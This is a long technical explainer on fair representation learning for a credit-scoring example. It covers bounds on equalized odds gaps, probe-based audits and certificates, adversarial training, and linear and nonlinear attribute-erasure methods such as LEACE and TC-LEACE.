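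I think this argument works better against equalized odds than for marginal independence. *Classification* accepts that equalized odds "does no good" with an inadequate label, but replies that the objection applies to any supervised learning on that label, and that it may be best to stop using it. Demographic parity fixes how many people a bank approves from each group, but if the bank still trains on biased labels, those labels still influence which people it picks.

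Finally, parity may be the goal in its own right. Some people hold that all groups have an equal claim to a resource, so it should be divided in proportion to their numbers. Regulators have also used selection rates as a test. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80 percent rule, the ratio of two groups' selection rates should be at least 0.8. The first bank in the running example approved 38% of group 1 and 56% of group 0, a ratio of 0.68, so it would fail a test of this kind despite satisfying equalized odds exactly. Equalized odds can still help someone who wants to narrow the difference in approval rates without eliminating it. By McNamara's identity, the difference shrinks from the base-rate gap to that gap multiplied by TPR − FPR.

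The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a framework for assessing profiling that selects people for closer investigation. It calls for checking whether each group's share of those selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this criterion is equivalent to demographic parity, and warn that meeting it doesn't show whether the error rates are equal. Failing to meet it doesn't show that they are unequal, either. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors look for a difference in base rates, or estimate one, before drawing conclusions from parity alone.

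## How large can the gap be when independence is only approximate?

If Z has nearly the same distribution among both groups' repayers, no classifier that uses only Z can approve the two groups' repayers at very different rates. The largest possible gap between those rates is the total variation distance between the two distributions, and the same is true of defaulters. An auditor doesn't know this distance and has to estimate it from a sample, usually with a model that may be too weak to detect the difference.

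### The worst classifier is the best adversary

Suppose the bureau's encoder falls slightly short among repayers, while defaulters still have the same codes in both groups:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers, group 0 (P₀) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Repayers, group 1 (P₁) | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If a bank approves applicants whose codes are in a set S, it approves a share P₀(S) of group 0's repayers and P₁(S) of group 1's. The gap between these shares is widest when the bank approves the codes that are more common in one group and refuses those that are more common in the other. Approving only code 2 gives shares of 60% and 55%, a gap of 5 percentage points. Four of the eight possible rules have this gap and the other four have none. The total variation distance is the largest of these gaps, 0.05. Randomizing approvals can't widen the gap further, because a randomized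 rule only averages the gaps of fixed rules.

An adversary that guesses the group of a repayer faces the same problem. If it answers "group 0" for codes in S and "group 1" for the rest, it is right about a share P₀(S) of group 0 and 1 − P₁(S) of group 1. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

½ · (P₀(S) + 1 − P₁(S)) = ½ + ½ · (P₀(S) − P₁(S)).

With S = {2}, the adversary's balanced accuracy is (0.60 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.525. Doubling it and subtracting one gives the gap of 0.05. Every adversary is also a possible approval rule, so the worst gap in a label class is twice the best adversary's balanced accuracy, minus one. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses this relationship to bound the demographic parity gap, and extends it to equalized odds by applying it within each label class.

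The worst equalized odds gap is the larger of the two classes' distances, which here is 5 points. Some papers instead add the two classes' differences, and for them the sum of the distances is only an upper limit. A single rule may not reach it, because the codes that best separate the groups' repayers may not be the ones that best separate their defaulters. Zhao and colleagues define the "balanced error rate" as the sum, rather than the average, of the adversary's two error rates. Here it is 0.40 for group 0 plus 0.55 for group 1, or 0.95. The worst gap is one minus that rate, without doubling it first.

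### A small average can hide a large gap

Many methods limit mutual information instead of distance. For equalized odds, the relevant quantity is I(Z;A|Y), the average information that Z carries about the group within label classes. A limit on it implies a limit on the gap, in five steps:

1. Take one label class. Let p be group 0's share of the class, T the distance between P₀ and P₁, and M = p·P₀ + (1 − p)·P₁ the distribution of Z in the class as a whole.
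2. The information in this class is I_y = p·KL(P₀‖M) + (1 − p)·KL(P₁‖M). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.
3. M lies between the two groups' distributions, at a distance of (1 − p)·T from P₀ and p·T from P₁.
4. Pinsker's inequality puts KL at no less than twice the squared total variation distance, if KL is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). So I_y ≥ 2p(1 − p)²T² + 2(1 − p)p²T² = 2p(1 − p)T².
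5. I(Z;A|Y) is the sum of P(y)·I_y over the classes. No term is negative, so I_y ≤ I(Z;A|Y) / P(y).

Combining the last two steps gives

T ≤ √( I(Z;A|Y) / (2 · P(y) · p(1 − p)) ).

Suppose I(Z;A|Y) is 0.01 nats and the groups are equally common in each class. If a class makes up half the population, the gap between groups in that class can be at most 20 percentage points. If it makes up a tenth, the limit rises to about 45 points.

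Gaps of that size can occur. Suppose a tenth of applicants default, and 72% of group 0's defaulters and 28% of group 1's get a high code. Among defaulters, the code then carries 0.10 nats of information about the group. If it carries none among repayers, the average over all applicants is only 0.01 nats, but a bank that approves everyone with a high code has a false positive gap of 44 points.

In other cases the formula overstates the worst possible gap. For the repayers in the three-code table, p = 2/3 and I_y is 0.0028 nats, so the formula allows a gap of 7.9 points, but the true worst gap is 5. The square root also makes small gaps hard to guarantee, since halving the permitted gap requires cutting I_y to a quarter of its value.

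Song and colleagues trained a representation of Adult, a US census dataset, with several such limits at once, and its conditional mutual information was 0.09. If that figure is in nats, it permits a gap of at least 60 points in one of the classes, however the population divides. Their logistic regression's differences in true and false positive rates added up to only 12 points. The 0.09 may be too low if it comes from an adversary, because their adversarial estimate is an upper bound only when the adversary is optimal.

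Luo and colleagues tried to guarantee demographic parity through mutual information and found it impractical. To guarantee a parity gap below 20 points on Adult, the inequality they borrowed from earlier work required I(Z;A) below 0.0044 nats. The derivation above, applied to the whole population, would allow up to 0.018 nats. They also couldn't compute I(Z;A), so they limited a larger quantity that includes the information Z retains about X within each group. Downstream users want that information, and the resulting representations predicted poorly, though their parity gaps were near zero.

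### What a probe's score implies

Auditors often report a probe's AUROC, the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. Within a label class, this is the probability that the probe scores a random member of group 0 higher than a random member of group 1, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

The curve plots the share of group 0 above each possible threshold against the share of group 1 above it. Its height over the diagonal is the gap a bank would create by approving everyone above that threshold, so it cannot exceed T. The curve therefore never rises above the line y = x + T or the top of the square, so the area under it is at most ½ + T − T²/2.

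The best possible probe also has a minimum area. Its curve reaches height T over the diagonal and bows outward, so it lies on or above the two straight lines that join that point to the corners. The area under those lines is ½ + T/2. If a is the best probe's AUROC, the two limits together give

1 − √(2 − 2a) ≤ T ≤ 2a − 1.

| Best possible AUROC within the class | Worst gap is at least | Worst gap is at most |
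|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 2 points | 4 points |
| 0.55 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 11 points | 20 points |
| 0.70 | 23 points | 40 points |
| 0.90 | 55 points | 80 points |

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the formula ½ + T − T²/2 for the score of the best detector of machine-written text. In general, the formula gives an upper bound that the best detector may not reach. For the repayers in the three-code table, the bound is 0.549, while the best probe scores 0.5325. An auditor who knew only the probe's score could place the worst gap between 3.3 and 6.5 points.

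The left side of the inequality holds for any probe, because no probe's curve can rise more than T above the diagonal, but the right side is guaranteed only for the best possible probe. A weak probe with an AUROC of 0.55 therefore shows that the worst gap is at least 5 points but puts no upper limit on it. In the earlier example, two coin flips always agree in group 0 and always disagree in group 1. A probe that adds up weighted coordinates has an AUROC of 0.5 there, yet a bank that approves people whose flips agree has a gap of 100 points. The adversary trained with the encoder is often a weak probe too.

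The lower bound can account for sampling error. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) adds the shares of each group that a probe classifies correctly, subtracts one, and then subtracts a margin for chance. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 60% of 600 repayers in group 0 and 50% of 300 in group 1, none of them from its training data. The estimate is 10 points with a standard error of 3.5, so the auditor can be 95% confident that the worst gap is at least 4 points. Testing the probe on more people shrinks the margin but doesn't improve a weak probe. In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), the proof that a classifier-based estimate converges relies on the classifier's error rate approaching the lowest possible one.

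### Certificates from a finite sample

A data owner who wants to make a public promise about the gap needs an upper limit on it. A certificate is such a limit, calculated from a sample and correct with a stated probability.

With three codes, the bureau can calculate an upper bound on the gap by hand. Of the eight possible approval rules, the two that approve everyone or no one have no gap, and the other six form three pairs of opposites with equal gaps, so there are three gaps to check among repayers and three among defaulters. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a sample gap is far from the true one, and a union bound adds up these chances to cover all six gaps at once. With 10,000 applicants from each group and the usual base rates, the bureau can be 95% confident that the worst gap among repayers is at most 3.7 points above the largest one in the sample. With 100 applicants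 from each group, the margin is 37 points.

The margin grows with the number of codes, because each added code roughly doubles the number of possible rules. At 100 codes, the larger sample gives a margin of 13.5 points. A neural encoder with continuous outputs allows infinitely many rules, so this method gives no limit.

Jovanović and colleagues therefore restrict the encoder to finitely many outputs. A decision tree sorts people into cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. They estimate each group's share of each cell, add confidence margins, and calculate the highest balanced accuracy that any adversary could achieve. This gives a certificate, a limit that holds for every downstream classifier without assumptions about the shape of the data. The researchers describe their certificates as tight, and some are lower than the gaps measured for earlier methods. Luo and colleagues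 found them loose, often several times the limit a user had asked for.

The method that Luo and colleagues propose, FRG, allows continuous representations and lets the user choose both the limit and the confidence level. It works in three stages:

1. It trains an encoder on one part of the data.
2. It trains a separate adversary on the same part to predict the group from Z.
3. It runs the adversary on data set aside for the purpose and calculates an upper confidence limit on the adversary's gap. If this is below the user's limit, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

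FRG tests only one encoder, because testing encoders until one passed would make a pass by chance likely. To certify equalized odds instead of demographic parity, FRG runs the test separately on positives and negatives and allows each test half the permitted chance of error.

The weak point is the adversary, because the proof assumes an optimal one, while in practice FRG uses a neural network trained to approximate it. In the coin-flip example, an adversary limited to weighted sums would detect no dependence, and FRG would release the encoder with high confidence. Setting aside more data wouldn't help. In experiments on three datasets, FRG kept the parity gap within the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, but with only 20 runs per setting, even 20 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The worst-case tasks also relied on trained models, so the experiments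 couldn't detect a gap that such models miss.

*Kernel-based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) replaces the adversary with a formula based on maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the groups' averages over a large family of smooth functions of Z. Before this comparison, the method combines each group's two label classes into one distribution, using group 0's base rate for both groups.

This step can hide a violation. Suppose group 0 has a base rate of 60%, and the code is high for 80% of its repayers and 20% of its defaulters. In group 1, the code is high for 60% of repayers and 50% of defaulters. If repayers are weighted by 0.6 and defaulters by 0.4, both groups have a high code 56% of the time, so the criterion is zero. But a bank that approves applicants with high codes has a gap of 20 points in true positive rates and 30 points in false positive rates. Calculating the discrepancy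 separately in each class would reveal both gaps.

Ni and Huo also prove a bound on sampling error that holds for all encoders in a family at once, including the one that training selects. The bound applies to the square of the criterion, so it is weak when the criterion is near zero. With their scaling, equal groups and 10,000 people, the first term of the bound alone allows a true value of 0.28 when the sample value is zero. Their paper is purely theoretical.

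All three approaches need labels if the goal is equalized odds, but their other assumptions differ:

| | Labels | Sampling | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | The task's label for everyone in the certifying sample | A finite sample from the population, whatever its distribution | The encoder has finitely many outputs |
| Luo and colleagues | The downstream task's label for everyone in the test sample | Independent draws, and enough of them for averages to be nearly normal | The adversary is optimal |
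| Ni and Huo | The label, and group 0's base rate | Independent draws from each group after reweighting by label | The kernel is bounded and smooth, and the encoder family is not too complex |

### When the label is continuous

With a yes-or-no label, an auditor can test conditional independence by comparing the groups' representations among repayers and then among defaulters. Shuffling the group labels within each class shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The test controls the rate of false alarms, but a non-significant result doesn't put an upper limit on the gap.

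If the label is continuous, such as income, hardly any two people share the same value. The auditor has to compare people with similar incomes, which can make a representation appear to violate conditional independence when it doesn't. Suppose Z is the person's income, so it is exactly independent of the group given income. In the band from $20,000 to $30,000, members of group 0 earn $27,000 on average and members of group 1 earn $23,000. Z therefore helps predict the group within the band, even though conditional independence holds.

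Narrower bands reduce this problem but can't eliminate it for every possible distribution. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every distribution that satisfies conditional independence, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting any violation (cited in He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025, *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*). This is because Z and A could both depend on a very fine detail of the label, such as its tenth decimal place. They would then be independent given the exact label but would look dependent in any realistic sample.

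Useful tests therefore have to assume that the distributions change smoothly with the label. He et al. studied a widely used kernel test, which estimates how Z and A typically vary with the label and checks whether the remaining variation in Z is related to that in A. They traced its false alarms largely to errors in those estimates. Choosing a suitable kernel for the label makes the test better at detecting violations, but also tends to cause more false alarms. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) shows that a related test can control false alarms for a limited time if the estimates are accurate enough, though the known guarantees on their accuracy improve slowly with more data.

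### The gap an accuracy-seeking bank would create

All these limits are for the worst possible classifier. A bank that only wants to make few errors may create a much smaller gap, or it may create the largest one by accident. With the three codes in this section's first table, the most accurate rule is to approve only code 2, and its gap of 5 points is the largest possible.

The opposite can happen when the leaked information is of little use for predicting repayment. In the earlier example, the codes were exactly independent of group within each class. The encoder could also output a marker that is 1 for 65% of group 0 and 35% of group 1, among repayers and defaulters alike. A malicious bank can then approve everyone whose marker is 1, which gives a gap of 30 points. The most accurate rule still ignores the marker and approves only applicants with code 2, so its gap is zero.

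Real data show similar differences. On the Dutch census dataset, Parikh and colleagues report a within-class probe score of 0.77 after ordinary training, but an equalized odds gap of only 5 points. If that score is an AUROC, some other classifier on the same representation would have a gap of at least 32 points. Luo and colleagues found that rival methods exceeded their parity limits more often when the downstream task was to predict the group itself than when it was an ordinary task.

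A small increase in dependence can also sharply widen an accurate classifier's gap. In the marker example, suppose the shares change from 65% and 35% to 70% and 30%. The marker now predicts group, and through the base rates repayment, just well enough that approving people with code 1 whose marker is 1 improves accuracy. The most accurate rule then approves 81% of group 0's repayers and 69% of group 1's, along with 31% and 19% of their defaulters. Its gap has grown from zero to 12 points, and the worst possible gap has grown from 30 to 40.

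## How are such representations trained, and why does the attribute often survive?

All these bounds take the encoder as given, but the bureau has to train one. The usual method trains it against an adversary that predicts the group from Z. The adversary often ends up doing no better than chance, yet a new probe trained on the finished representation can still predict the group.

### Training against an adversary

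The bureau trains three neural networks together. The encoder turns each record X into Z, a task classifier predicts the label from Z, and the adversary predicts the group from Z. Each of the two predictors has a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The encoder's objective, as Zhao and colleagues describe the standard version, is to minimize

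task loss − λ · adversary loss,

where the trade-off weight λ sets how much accuracy the bureau will give up to hide the group. One training step goes like this:

1. The encoder computes Z for a batch of applicants.
2. The task classifier predicts who repaid, the adversary predicts who belongs to which group, and the program computes both losses.
3. The program adjusts the task classifier to reduce the task loss, and the adversary to reduce the adversary loss.
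4. It adjusts the encoder to reduce the task loss and *increase* the adversary loss.

The adjustments follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses gradient reversal to make all the adjustments in one pass. A layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves Z unchanged on the way forward but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Madras and colleagues instead alternate between updating the encoder with the adversary fixed and updating the adversary with the encoder fixed. Their method, LAFTR, can also include a decoder that reconstructs X from Z and A. Since the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't have to contain it.

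λ is hard to choose. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, but when Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, set it to 5 for a tweet classifier, accuracy never rose above 50%, which is chance on a balanced two-way task. The two goals can also conflict within a single training step, because a change that improves the task classifier may also help the adversary. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, remove the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, so that improving the prediction never helps the adversary.

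In principle, this procedure can remove all information about the group from Z. The lowest loss any adversary can reach is H(A|Z), the uncertainty about the group that remains once Z is known. The mutual information between Z and A is H(A) − H(A|Z), so it falls to zero when the encoder raises the *best* adversary's loss to H(A). For two groups of equal size, H(A) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A weaker adversary has a higher loss, so its loss can reach 0.693 while Z still reveals the group.

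### Comparing people with the same label

An adversary that sees only Z pushes the encoder towards marginal independence, even when class-conditional independence already holds. With the original three-code encoder, the best adversary's loss over the whole population is 0.677, slightly below the 0.693 expected from chance, so training would keep blurring the codes, which would make them worse at predicting repayment.

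Zhao and colleagues avoid this by training two adversaries, one on people with positive labels and one on people with negative labels. Each adversary's loss is its balanced error rate, so always guessing the larger group doesn't lower the loss.

LAFTR uses a single adversary that receives the label along with Z. Madras and colleagues average its errors within each of the four combinations of label and group, then subtract the sum of the four averages from two. For the slightly leaky three-code table, the best adversary's average errors are 0.40 and 0.55 for the two groups of repayers, and its averages for the two groups of defaulters sum to 1. The result is 2 − 1.95 = 0.05, which is the total variation distance between the groups, summed over the two classes. The encoder is trained to reduce this number to zero.

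The training objective affects which differences between groups remain large. Song and colleagues report that on the Adult census data, LAFTR trained for demographic parity had a parity gap of 3 points, but its between-group differences in true and false positive rates added up to 24 points. When trained for equalized odds, it had a parity gap of 12.5 points, and the differences in rates added up to 7.4 points.

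Zhang and colleagues also give the adversary the true label, but pair it with the task classifier's output instead of Z. In the running example, an adversary that knows only the label has a loss of 0.647, because repayers are more often in group 0 and defaulters more often in group 1. They prove that the classifier satisfies equalized odds if no adversary can achieve a lower loss than one that knows only the label. Their argument that training reaches this point assumes that the two networks converge and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape, which they acknowledge is rare with neural networks.

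The larger problem for the bureau is that this proof covers one classifier, and the bank will discard that classifier and train its own on Z. Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, compared the two targets on artificial images of four spots. Two of the spots shared one intensity, which the classifier was allowed to use, and the other two shared a second, protected intensity. The researchers measured how strongly the learned features depended on the protected intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1:

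| What the training constrained | Balanced accuracy | Dependence on the protected intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94% | 0.432 |
| The output, given the label | 87% | 0.298 |
| The representation, given the label | 84% | 0.055 |

A classifier that used only the permitted intensity could reach 83%. Constraining the output left most of the dependence in the features, where a later classifier could use it.

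Restricting the adversary's training data to one class can also condition it on the label. Beutel and colleagues did not give their adversary the label, but they varied which people it trained on. Their task was to predict from the Adult data whether someone earned over $50,000, with gender as the sensitive attribute. When the adversary trained only on high earners, the gender gap in correct predictions shrank most among high earners. When it trained only on low earners, the gap shrank most among low earners. Training on both classes helped on every measure, but without the label, the adversary still doesn't test each class separately.

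Beutel and colleagues also found that an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women improved fairness much more than one trained on the original mix. The results also varied less between runs, though accuracy fell further. Even 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a clear effect, which is encouraging for a bureau that knows few applicants' groups. But they measured one classifier's gaps and didn't train a fresh probe to see what the representation still contained.

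### Methods that replace the adversary

Other methods penalize a measure of dependence directly, and each of these has a class-conditional form:

| Method | What training reduces | How to condition on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covariance | A contrast between distances across groups and distances within them | Compute it within each label class, then average |
| Mutual information | The information Z carries about A | Average the information within label classes |
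| Contrastive loss | The distance between the representations of paired people | Pair people who share a label but not a group |
| Normalizing flow | The distance between the groups' probability densities | Compare densities within each label class |

Distance covariance is the easiest to calculate. With two groups, it is proportional to

2 · (average distance between members of different groups) − (average distance within group 0) − (average distance within group 1),

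where "distance" is the ordinary distance between two people's representations. The result is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution. Shi and colleagues add this penalty to the task loss and subtract a second term that rewards dependence between Z and the label. Their method needs no adversary, so nothing has to chase a moving target.

Its class-conditional form gives very little weight to a rare label. The estimate compares people in sets of four, and Shi and colleagues weight each class by the number of such sets it contains, which in a large population is proportional to the fourth power of the class's share. If a tenth of applicants default, the defaulters get about 1/6,600 of the total weight. The penalty is still zero only when both classes are aligned, but training does almost nothing to make the encoder align the defaulters. A bureau worried about false positive rates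 would do better to weight the classes equally.

Mutual information is the natural target in theory, but it is hard to estimate. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, note that a reliable lower bound on it needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information, and that small changes in the data can shift the estimate. They instead use a Wasserstein measure, which is how far probability would have to move to turn the joint distribution of two quantities into one where they are independent. Their method trains a second network to predict the sensitive attribute and penalizes dependence between the two networks' hidden layers. The penalty applies across all labels together, so it targets marginal independence. They also connect a class-conditional version of the measure to equal opportunity, but only for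 predictions, not representations.

A class-conditional contrastive loss pulls together the representations of people with the same label, such as repayers from groups 0 and 1, and pushes repayers away from defaulters. If this worked perfectly, all repayers would share one point and all defaulters another. Z would then encode only the label, so class-conditional independence would hold exactly. For new applicants, however, the encoder has to infer the label from X. If it is wrong about group 1's repayers more often than group 0's, more of group 1's repayers land near the defaulters' point, and the gap between the groups returns.

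A normalizing flow is an invertible network that lets researchers calculate the density of every output from the density of the inputs, and so compare the groups' densities directly. Mislav Balunović and colleagues, who introduced fair normalizing flows, gave each group its own flow. Someone who sees only Z then can't tell which flow to invert, so information about the group can disappear even though each flow is reversible. The accuracy of the comparison depends on how well the input densities are estimated.

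Parikh and colleagues trained marginal and class-conditional flows on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Within label classes, the best probe for the sensitive attribute on the class-conditional representations had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.62. By the inequality in the previous section, some downstream classifier has an equalized odds gap of at least 3 points when the AUROC is 0.53 and at least 13 points when it is 0.62. None of the methods they tried reached exact independence.

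### When the adversary fails but a fresh probe succeeds

An adversary can fail even when the encoder has removed no information about the group. Suppose one coordinate of Z is positive for everyone in group 0 and negative for everyone in group 1. The adversary learns this rule, and the next updates to the encoder reverse the signs. The adversary's accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but Z still reveals everyone's group. If this cycle repeats, the adversary's accuracy can average 50% with no information lost. A new probe trained afterward can predict the group more easily because the encoder has stopped changing.

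Elazar and Goldberg demonstrated the problem in 2018 with tweets, using the small recurrent networks of the time. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The sensitive attributes were the tweeter's race, gender and age, with race inferred largely from dialect and location. They balanced the data so that every combination of label and group was equally common, so chance accuracy was 50% for predicting either the label or the group.

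During training on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy settled around 50%. After 50 passes through the data it stood at 49.0%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the "attacker", with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same data. It reached 56.0%. The pattern held for all four pairs of task and attribute:

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, ordinary training | Attacker, adversarial training |
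|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

These accuracies are for everyone together, but because the design is balanced, they also show that an approval rule can violate equalized odds. An attacker with 56% accuracy can itself be used as an approval rule, and its approval rates differ by 12 points between the groups. Since half of each group has each label, that difference is the average of the differences in true and false positive rates, so at least one of them must be 12 points or more. For the attacker with 63.1% accuracy, the figure is 26 points.

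Elazar and Goldberg found that the encoder had not merely memorized how to hide race in its training tweets, because attackers could recover the attributes from the training data too, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets that neither network had seen, the attacker for race on the sentiment task did better than before, at 59.7%. Rare words seem to be part of the explanation, since the tweets whose authors' race the attackers consistently identified contained less common words, which the encoder had fewer chances to adjust.

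They also tried to strengthen the adversary. Enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 helped with gender and age but not with race on the sentiment task. Larger values of λ gave mixed results and made training unstable. Using five adversaries with different starting weights reduced the attacker's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task wouldn't train. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

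### A larger test

Six years later, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, tested eight methods on six datasets. They repeated the training on 15 random splits of each dataset, with the trade-off weight at eleven settings from zero to its maximum. They then ran automated machine learning software on each representation to search many kinds of model for the best predictor of the sensitive attribute. In all, they ran about 225,000 ordinary model fits and 110,000 automated ones.

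The results depended on the kind of encoder. When the encoder added randomness or rounded its outputs to a few values, the software's accuracy fell towards chance as the trade-off weight increased. Accuracy stayed well above chance at many or all settings for methods with deterministic encoders and continuous outputs, including adversarial training with gradient reversal. Cerrato and colleagues measured leakage overall, which suits the methods because they aim at marginal independence.

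Some of the leaky representations still led to similar approval rates in both groups. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that this happened because the task classifiers built on them were weak. When the label and the group are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also tends to approve both groups at similar rates.

They also offer a theoretical reason. If a network never maps two different records to the same point, someone who knows the network can recover X from Z, so Z carries exactly as much information about A as X does. Their theorem applies this to deterministic networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as the sigmoid. As stated, the theorem is too strong, because a network whose weights are all zero gives every record the same representation, whatever the activation function. In a finite dataset, though, ordinary weights rarely send two different records to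 exactly the same point. Training can move the groups' points so close together that some classifiers can't separate them, but a more flexible classifier may still be able to.

The theorem doesn't apply to encoders that use rounding, added noise or activation functions that send many inputs to zero, but these encoders can still fail to remove the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues also tested the adversarial method with one such activation function, ReLU, and it didn't remove the attribute consistently. The theorem gives another reason to prefer encoders with few possible outputs, such as the three codes or the decision-tree cells of Jovanović and colleagues.

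### Small cells

Class-conditional training is limited by the number of examples in the smallest combination of label and group. In the Adult data, Beutel and colleagues report that only 15% of high earners were women. Given the other shares they report, a random batch of 32 people contains about one high-earning woman on average. An adversary for the high-income class has to learn from that one example how women's representations differ from men's. Weighting the example to count as much as all the men in the class doesn't supply more examples.

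When a cell is small, the adversary may miss a real difference, or it may fit peculiarities of the few people in the cell, so that the encoder learns to remove those instead. With 80 people in a cell, the standard error of an approval rate near 50% is 5.6 percentage points. In the Communities and Crime data that Parikh and colleagues used, one group had a cell of fewer than 80 rows. That dataset was the only one of theirs where class-conditional training failed to reduce the equalized odds gap.

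The obvious remedy is to collect more data on the rare combination. Drawing equal numbers from all four combinations stabilizes the updates but repeats the same few people from the rare one, so the bureau should keep some of those people out of training for the final probe.

### Erasing linear information

Another approach removes information from a finished representation. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until linear classifiers can no longer predict the group. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the repetition with a formula. It rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, removes the single direction along which the two groups' averages differ, and reverses the scaling. Of the linear transformations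 that equalize the averages, LEACE changes the representation least.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, once the groups have equal averages, no linear predictor of the group achieves a lower expected loss than a constant, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. Distributions with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose a coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability in group 0 and always 0 in group 1. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, but squaring the coordinate reveals everyone's group.

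The guarantee doesn't even cover every linear classifier. A bank that approves people whose coordinate is above 0.5 is using a linear classifier, and it approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. A linear model trained with cross-entropy to predict the group would learn nothing from the coordinate, but the bank trains its model to predict repayment and then chooses its own threshold.

LEACE also doesn't use the label, so it is subject to a linear version of the conflict between parity and equalized odds. Suppose a score averages 1 among repayers and 0 among defaulters in both groups. With the usual base rates, the overall averages are 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1, and LEACE has to equalize them. If the distance between repayers and defaulters stays at 1, group 1's repayers and defaulters must both end up averaging 0.3 higher than group 0's, even though the groups had the same average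 within each label class before the erasure.

He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose base rates differ and the representation's average still differs between the label classes. If the groups' overall averages are equal, their averages must differ within at least one class. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the directions along which the groups' averages differ *within* label classes, of which there are at most two for a yes-or-no label. Fitting it requires both the label and the group, but the bureau can then apply the same transformation to everyone without knowing either.

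They tested the idea on 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.885. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable within each diagnosis, even though an attacker using only the embeddings scored below 0.885 overall. An auditor might take that lower score as evidence of success. LEACE also made linear models less accurate at diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of that accuracy, with within-class leakage close to LEACE's.

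Like LEACE, TC-LEACE doesn't remove differences that leave the averages unchanged. If the coordinate in the earlier example followed that pattern within each label class, TC-LEACE wouldn't alter it either. Both guarantees hold exactly only on the data used to fit the transformation. On new data, the squared difference that remains grows with the number of coordinates and shrinks with the number of people in the fitting sample. He and colleagues used embeddings with 768 coordinates, so a small sample would leave a noticeable difference.

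### Erasing nonlinear information

Researchers have tried to extend erasure to nonlinear predictors since the first linear methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that earlier nonlinear adversaries often left some of the attribute behind and could be unstable to train, much as Elazar and Goldberg had found with text. The paper's method trains an encoder to produce a code that is independent of the attribute, and a decoder to rebuild the original embedding from the code and the attribute, so that the code keeps the embedding's other information. The guarantee covers nonlinear predictors, but it holds only if training achieves that independence.

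Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, gradually modify finished embeddings and track how much useful information is lost at each stage. Their method, Obliviator, kept more task accuracy for a given level of protection than the methods they compared it with. Less information was lost with more capable models, whose embeddings keep the attribute and the task information better separated. This gives a bureau some reason to prefer a stronger base model even if its embeddings reveal the group more clearly at the start.

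Both methods are designed to remove the attribute overall, which conflicts with equalized odds when base rates differ. The bureau needs independence given the label, so nonlinear erasure would have to remove the attribute separately among repayers and among defaulters.

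## What have experiments found?

Exact independence given the label provably gives equalized odds, so experiments test whether the approximate independence achieved in training is close enough to shrink the gap in error rates between groups. In the largest comparison it usually was, provided the training conditioned on the label. In experiments on text, leakage of the sensitive attribute was almost uncorrelated with error-rate gaps, but leakage was measured across all labels together, so these experiments don't directly test independence given the label.

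### Marginal and class-conditional training side by side

In the most direct comparison, published in September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared their marginal and class-conditional flows with ordinary training that ignores fairness. They did 1,800 runs on five tabular datasets and another 60 on two chest X-ray tasks, with three random seeds per setting.

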